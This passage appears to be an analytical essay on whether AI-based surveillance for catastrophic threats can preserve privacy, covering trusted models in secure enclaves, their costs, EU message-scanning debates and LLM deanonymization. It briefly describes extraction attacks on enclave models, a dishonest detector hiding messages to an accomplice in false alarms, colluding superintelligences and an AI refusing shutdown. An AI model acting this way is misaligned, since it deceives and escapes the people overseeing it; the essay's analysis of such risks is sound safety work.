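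### A trusted model that keeps no memory

A small program can detect a wake word or a 30-letter piece of DNA by matching a fixed pattern, but a conversation about a plot has no such pattern, so a detector must interpret its meaning. Language models can do this to some extent, but they normally need the text unencrypted.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes letting a model read the text while ensuring that it cannot reveal anything beyond a permitted answer. The model would act as a trusted third party. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could each give the model a figure, and it could answer only "first" or "second".

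The model must keep no memory of what it has read, so nothing can leak after it answers. Information must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the users must be able to check that the right model is running with the right instructions. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. As a hypothetical example, the paper describes a model built into a chip. The users X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, let it answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and erase its memory by cutting the power.

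One of the paper's examples closely resembles an AI that monitors people. A landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the property, but the tenant does not want the landlord to see the camera recordings. They agree on a model and an instruction to answer "YES" only if the space is severely damaged. At the end of each day, the model checks the recordings and alerts the landlord and tenant only if the answer is yes.

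The camera in this example still records all day, and the recording remains after the model forgets it, so the tenant also depends on whoever stores it. Likewise, a model without a memory can detect plots that develop over months only if some other system keeps the records. That system could encrypt the records and let only the model decrypt them. This would be much safer than an open archive, but the records would stay private only as long as the key was secure.

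The arrangement also gives the model itself all the data in readable form, whereas under multiparty computation no single machine ever has that. The model understands the data, so anyone who thinks that understanding data is enough to count as accessing it would say that people still lose some privacy.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on proofs and well-studied mathematical problems. An instruction in ordinary language is too vague for a proof that the model will always follow it. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check whether 1,000 random networks, representing maps like those described earlier, were correctly coloured. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the good ones. Much stronger models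 have since replaced it, so these figures are a poor guide to what is possible now. The model more often wrote a correct program for checking the colours than checked them correctly itself, and this finding may hold for longer. For tasks with exact rules, a model could write an ordinary program to act as the detector.

Duddu and He, of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo, say they are the first to build such a system. They run language models in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its owner's software, cannot read. To check what is running inside, an outsider sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave combines it with a digital fingerprint of its program and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip is running that program now.

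In one task, two banks want to know what kinds of suspicious behaviour both have seen, without disclosing the accounts. One has a customer who makes deposits just under $10,000, and the other has an account that splits deposits to stay below a threshold. Private set intersection would find nothing in common because the entries differ, but a language model can recognise that both describe the same trick.

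The enclave alone did not protect the secrets, because the model could reveal them in its answers. When Duddu and He asked questions designed to extract protected details, the unprotected models revealed them in 49 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions, and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. These defences reduced leaks to 4 per cent or less, but made performance somewhat worse on most tasks.

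That is a large improvement, but not a guarantee. If each hostile question had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 questions would succeed is about 95 per cent. The test for paraphrased leaks may also miss some, because Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to remove leaks and to judge whether any remained. A hint missed during removal could be missed again during judging for the same reason. A detector that can answer only "yes" or "no" avoids most of these problems because it cannot quote anyone's letters.

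People would still have to trust the hardware. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts chipmakers such as Intel and Nvidia, and exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2025 that Nvidia's H100, the type of processor Duddu and He later used, could not guarantee that its working memory stayed confidential or that it kept nothing between tasks. Operators would have to isolate it and switch it off and on again. If the United States and China founded the watchman together, they might not both accept a signature that depends on an American company's key.

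An outsider who could see which files an AI opened, and in what order, could learn whom it suspected. Duddu and He found that someone who saw which records their system consulted could pick out a relevant one 63 per cent of the time. They reduced this to 5 per cent by making the system go through every record in the same order for every question. A detector therefore has to read everyone's file to hide whom it suspects.

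### What private detection costs

Cryptography is fast enough for simple comparisons and extremely slow for language models. Duddu and He collect several measurements, in which a token is a word or part of a word:

| Method | Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation | Running LLaMA-7B, a small language model | About 5 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee, another cryptographic system | Running the same model on ordinary processors | About 8 minutes per token |
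| THOR, also cryptographic | Processing 128 tokens with BERT-base, a much smaller model | About 10 minutes |
| Secure enclave | Running a language model | Less than 7 per cent extra |
| Secure enclave | Looking up items in a list of 67 million | About 3,700 lookups a second |

Checking one item per person per day for eight billion people would take about 93,000 lookups a second, which 25 machines could handle at the speed in the last row. Using multiparty computation to get a daily one-token verdict on each person from a language model would take about 28 million installations running day and night, even if reading the evidence took no time.

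In Duddu and He's enclave tests, the fastest model took 1.9 seconds to answer a question about a short document, or 0.26 seconds per question when it handled eight at once. At the faster rate, about 24,000 graphics processors could read one short document a day for everyone on Earth, and 2.4 million could read a hundred. A second model that checked for leaks took another 8.6 seconds per answer, but a yes-or-no detector could do without it.

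These models have only seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the largest models would need far more computation. Hiding which files the system opens is also slow, because the system has to go through every record. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of records, and Duddu and He consider it prohibitive beyond about 100,000, the population of a large town. The simple lookup scales much better because it only has to match entries on a fixed list.

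## What private detection cannot do against unforeseen threats

Private detection takes few resources when it checks for a fixed list of threats, but Bostrom's case for watching the whole world is based on technologies that nobody could have listed in advance. In his "easy nukes" story, Szilard has the idea behind the weapon on 12 September 1933. Experts who listed every known means of mass destruction the day before would have had no reason to include a metal object between two sheets of glass.

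SecureDNA is a signature detector, which looks for items on a list fixed in advance. To catch the first person to build Szilard's device, an emergency-only AI would need a general detector, which understands what it observes well enough to recognise threats nobody has listed.

### Threats that are on no list

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of searching for images of child sexual abuse. Perceptual hashing turns each picture into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. Resizing a picture changes its fingerprint little. The other method is to train a machine-learning model on examples so that it can recognise new images of the same type.

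The model is more flexible than a list of fingerprints, but somebody still has to choose the type and supply examples, and a catastrophe without precedent has none. On Nielsen's imaginary planet, where nobody has ever seen a fire, a model trained on past disasters would have no basis for flagging someone who makes a little oxygen and a spark.

Recognising new cases is hard even when the type of threat is familiar. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists and privacy experts signed an open letter about the European Union's plans to scan private messages. They claim that nobody can currently detect new abuse images, or adults grooming children, with error rates below a few per cent. Child-safety experts disagree, and the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles fingerprints of known images, has dismissed such concerns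 as misconceptions.

A detector with a 1 per cent error rate would be useless to an emergency-only AI, because it would wrongly flag 80 million people each time the AI tested everyone. But the letter concerns today's tools, and a superintelligence would presumably understand a conversation far better than they do. It would need to do more than match words from a list. When Abelson and colleagues wrote, Europol was using a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns. They expected phones that counted such words to report many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

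A general detector therefore has to interpret ordinary life, including what people say, buy and build. Its defenders can reply that a capable model could do this inside a sealed process, like the one that checks the landlord's camera recordings, and release only "threat" or "no threat". One day's answers for eight billion people would take up a gigabyte, and if nearly all of them were "no threat", they would reveal almost nothing about anyone.

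This is a strong reply to the worry that a general detector must expose everyone's life to other people, but it works less well once the detector raises an alarm. When SecureDNA finds a match, the matching entry identifies the hazard. An unlisted threat has no such entry, so if the detector reported only "threat" about a woman in Leeds, nobody would know whether to look for a flask, a machine or a computer program, or how to make it safe. The sealed process would have to release an explanation too, which might contain both her private messages and instructions for a new weapon.

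The detector could send its explanation to a second sealed system that plans the response, and to no one else. Innocent people would then be exposed to another machine only when the detector wrongly flagged them. But a person would have to read the explanation to judge whether an alarm was sensible.

A detector is also harder to test without a list of known threats. SecureDNA's developers can send it orders that contain known hazards and count how many it misses. Testers of a general detector could invent threats and keep them secret from its builders, but even a perfect score would not show how well it detects threats that nobody had imagined.

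Plotters would try to evade the detector. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers could hide 99.9 per cent of images from perceptual hashing with almost invisible changes. Such changes are easier to find with a copy of the detector to practise on. When Apple put a hashing program called NeuralHash on its phones, outsiders took barely two weeks to learn how it worked. A detector in a distant sealed computer would be harder to study, but people's data would have to leave their devices.

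### What a capable observer can infer

Designers can also give a detector less data, for example by removing names or blurring faces. These measures protect people less as observers become more capable. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that AI will lead to much more recording, more processing of recorded data, and more sophisticated interpretation.

An ordinary camera can already measure someone's heartbeat from slight changes in the colour of their face. The post also cites a 2018 study in which a neural network guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs and was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people. Half of the photographs showed gay people, so random guesses would have been right half the time. One critical response attributed the result mainly to styling such as hair and clothes, which people can change if they know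 what gives them away.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from what they write under pseudonyms. They found 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web then correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases.

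Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so one attempt for each of eight billion people would cost $8 billion to $32 billion, compared with more than $1 trillion a year for Bostrom's freedom tags. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues. Lermen and colleagues think the models threaten privacy mainly by making this work cheap.

In a larger test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. It answered only when it was confident, so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, and found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older method, which compared details such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent.

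These users had published their real names, so they probably took less care to hide than most people with pseudonyms. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the success rates too high. They also tried their agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to correctly identify nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, but the team had to judge the matches themselves and could not fully confirm them.

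The results also show that a model cannot infer much from very little data. The researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film comments into two apparent accounts and had the system match them. With 90 per cent of its answers correct, it matched only 3.1 per cent of the users whose two accounts had one film in common, but 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. An AI that recorded everyone's purchases, deliveries and electricity use would have far more data about each person than comments on ten films.

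Removing names from the data would therefore do little to hide people from such an AI. Its designers could limit what it reports and remembers as well as what it receives. If it could answer only one fixed question and then had to erase its work, the conclusions it reached along the way would matter much less.

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes a similar problem with laws against racial discrimination. A company that never records race can still combine permitted facts into a formula that works as a substitute for race. Data scientists have developed statistical techniques to check for this by examining what the formula does as well as what goes into it.

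The post calls this kind of restraint "polite ignorance" and doubts that society can rely on it for long. It predicts that fear of terrorism and war will lead governments to adopt mass surveillance, and that less urgent uses will follow. A machine that erased its conclusions would be more reliable than an official who had to pretend not to know them, as long as nobody removed the erasing step.

Limiting the output also requires a low false-alarm rate. If an alarm names one person out of eight billion, the choice of name can carry about 33 bits of hidden information. With three false alarms a year, a dishonest model could send an accomplice about 99 bits, enough for 12 letters at eight bits each. With 8,000 a day, it could send about 5,000 words daily.

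Limiting memory is harder, because a detector needs old records to notice a slow plot, and those records become more revealing as models improve. Someone who posted a few film reviews under a pseudonym ten years ago could reasonably have assumed that nobody would spend hours working out who wrote them. An AI that stored only data that seems harmless today might later infer a great deal from it.

### How a list of targets grows

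Limiting what a detection system reports protects people only while what it searches for stays the same. Much of the disagreement over scanning private messages is about whether the search would change. End-to-end encryption scrambles each message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. With client-side scanning, software on a person's own phone checks the message before encryption or after decryption and reports any match.

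Abelson and colleagues argue that such software could easily search for other material if someone added pictures of protest leaders to the list of abuse images or updated the software to scan text. In 2009, for example, China's government required sellers to install a program called Green Dam on new computers. Its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

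Apple tried to prevent this kind of expansion in the scanning system it announced in August 2021. The system would check photographs against a list of fingerprints before a user stored them on Apple's servers. A fingerprint could go on the list only if child-safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn about matches only after a phone had at least 30 of them. A second program and a human reviewer would check the pictures before Apple reported anyone.

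Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing the design but thought its safeguards were too weak. Apple could lower the threshold of 30 or drop the two-jurisdiction rule, and governments could press it to do so. It had already moved its Chinese users' data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could also satisfy the two-jurisdiction rule by submitting the same list.

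Other researchers showed how to make harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of targeted pictures, and Apple delayed the launch. It had abandoned the plan by December 2022, according to the archive of earlier posts in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

The European Union has been arguing about similar powers since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse online. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the proposal would have let authorities order companies, including encrypted services, to scan for abuse images and grooming. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt encrypted messages. In October 2025, Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning and making permanent a temporary exemption that lets companies scan voluntarily.

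By the autumn of 2026, both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU had rejected scanning encrypted content on people's devices, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, from the German outlet netzpolitik.org. They still disagreed about scanning unencrypted private messages. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament would allow surveillance only of particular users and only with a judge's permission.

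Ireland, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2026, then offered to restore compulsory orders. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, a summary of a report by heise online, describes a leaked Irish paper dated 27 November. The orders would apply to individual users or specific parts of a service and cover known and new abuse images. The negotiators would consider grooming later. Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on 2 December that the two sides had still not agreed on important points, six days before the negotiations were due to end.

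These negotiations only partly confirm the fear that a list always grows. The Commission's original proposal was broader than anything now under discussion, the regulation still concerns only child sexual abuse, and an elected parliament resisted in public for years. But governments kept returning to powers they had given up. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* reports that the Council wants companies to find at least as many abuse images as they do now, and fears that watching only individual suspects would find fewer. Their reason would also apply to an emergency-only AI, which would miss an attacker nobody suspected if it watched only suspects.

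Operators could make it harder to expand a list secretly by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, which would change if anyone altered a single entry. Everyone could then see when the list had changed, and could require proof that every phone or sensor used the same one. But the fingerprint would not reveal what the new entry was. Publishing the entries themselves might be illegal if they were abuse images, and for an emergency-only AI it could give people instructions for causing catastrophes.

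Several independent organisations could inspect each new entry in secret and approve it with their own keys. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper entry and a 5 per cent chance of blocking a genuine one. If all five must agree, an improper entry gets through once in 100,000 attempts, but a genuine one is blocked about 23 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, an improper entry gets through about 0.9 per cent of the time and a genuine one is blocked about 0.1 per cent of the time.

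The calculation assumes that the organisations make their mistakes independently, but after a terrorist attack, all five might face the same pressure to add a political movement to the list. Requiring organisations from rival countries to agree would help, though their rivalry could delay a genuine warning.

Forethought's nightwatchmen face this problem because they have to accept updates. If someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman needs to know. Forethought warns that a code that is too hard to change may prevent moral and social progress, and that rogue actors could alter one that is too easy to change. Attackers can also target the system that delivers updates. French and Dutch police gained access to Encrochat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by making its trusted update server send out an altered version of the app.

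A general detector has no list of methods that its builders could freeze. They could instead fix the size of the harm, for example by allowing the detector to report only plots that could kill 15 per cent of the world's population, one of Bostrom's thresholds for devastation. This would rule out reports of tax evasion and ordinary protest, no matter how the detector learned to recognise new weapons. But people would still have to trust the detector's predictions. A government that wanted to stop a protest movement could train the detector to predict that the movement would lead to civil war, without changing the published threshold.

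### An AI that can get the information another way

Encryption does not hide a message from someone who watches it being written. Client-side scanning already exploits this by reading messages on the user's device, where they are not encrypted. The scientists who wrote to the EU compared it to a camera in every living room that reports suspected domestic disputes to the police. A superintelligence with its own cameras, microphones and robots could likewise learn what a message contained without breaking the encryption.

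The most far-reaching reply is to separate the detector from the actor. The detector would receive everyone's data but control no robots or weapons. The actor would have overwhelming force but no general access to the data, and would act only after the detector sent a signed alarm. The night-watchman post already divides decisions, checks and action among different systems, but separating the detector from the actor would also limit what the most powerful system could see.

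Banks and armies have long used similar divisions. Abelson and colleagues recommend that security never depend on one person or component, because the worst failures often come from trusted insiders. Edward Snowden helped maintain the NSA's technical security, which let him take thousands of secret documents. Nick Leeson was able to ruin Barings Bank because its executives trusted him when he seemed to be earning most of its profits.

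Separating the detector from the actor would help even if the AI itself never misbehaved. Someone who stole only one of them would not get both the army of robots that the actor controls and the secrets that the detector holds, which could be used to blackmail officials.

The actor would still need to see enough to find a flask inside a building and to notice if someone tried to disable it. Designers could give it cameras that worked only near an alarm or around its own machinery. But an actor strong enough to overpower every government could probably install more cameras or seize the detector. If it would never do so, the division mainly guards against human misuse. If it might, the division could hold while the AI was still weak, but would become less reliable as the AI gained more factories and robots.

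Several systems could also check one another. Forethought suggests giving its nightwatchmen very different designs, so that a single bug could not disable all of them, but notes that more designs also make it likelier that one is flawed. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, nightwatchmen that share one design have a 1 per cent chance of all being flawed. With 100 designs, the chance that all are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 63 per cent, which matters greatly if one failure can destroy the universe.

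On Earth, several systems could watch the same places and act only when a majority agreed. With three systems and the same 1 per cent chance of a flaw in each, the chance that at least two are flawed is only 0.03 per cent. This again assumes that the flaws are independent, and there is some evidence against that. Abelson and colleagues report that changes to an image that fool one hashing program are likely to fool many others. Superintelligences that learned from similar data might also share blind spots, or they might cooperate against the people who expected them to check one another. Each additional system would also read everyone's messages.

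An expiry date would force people to decide again whether they still wanted the system. When the EU's temporary 2021 exemption for voluntary scanning came up for renewal, opponents had a real chance to stop the scanning. Parliament refused to extend the exemption, and it lapsed on 3 April 2026. But the EU revived it that July, and companies may now scan until 2028, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). The leaked Irish paper proposes extending it indefinitely.

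Forethought also suggests that its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. No equivalent moment is in sight on Earth, where a danger like easy nukes might never pass. An AI that nobody could overpower would also switch itself off only if its builders had managed to give it that goal, or at least to make it unable to refuse.

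### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen calls this whole problem "provably beneficial surveillance" and proposes it as a research aim. He asks whether a system could detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where appropriate and practical safeguards elsewhere. He does not think a purely mathematical proof is possible, because the guarantee concerns the real world.

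He offers the idea partly as an alternative to research on provably safe AI. He thinks that research helps only if good actors build the superintelligences, since bad actors could ignore it. A good surveillance system might stop the bad actors too, so safe surveillance would lead to safe superintelligence. He also thinks surveillance lends itself to monopoly and prevention more naturally than computing does.

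He is optimistic because so little has been tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided their work among people with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He considers changing this an obvious place to start. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what is possible when the people in charge try to put users first. He is also surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know, though he does not recommend them as models.

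That comparison gives some reason for hope, but these organisations still face courts, competitors and governments. Apple's concessions in China and Russia show that its conduct depends on who can pressure it. An emergency-only AI would be less vulnerable to outside pressure, and people would have fewer ways to correct it.

Nielsen says that "beneficial" would have to include freedom of action, many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology, but he does not define the term or say who should. He gives no design and describes the task as beyond the scope of his notes. He also doesn't explain how competition could restrain a system that tends towards monopoly. Competing watchers might expose one another's abuses, but each would need access to much of the same information, and somebody would have to decide which to believe when only one reported a new kind of threat.
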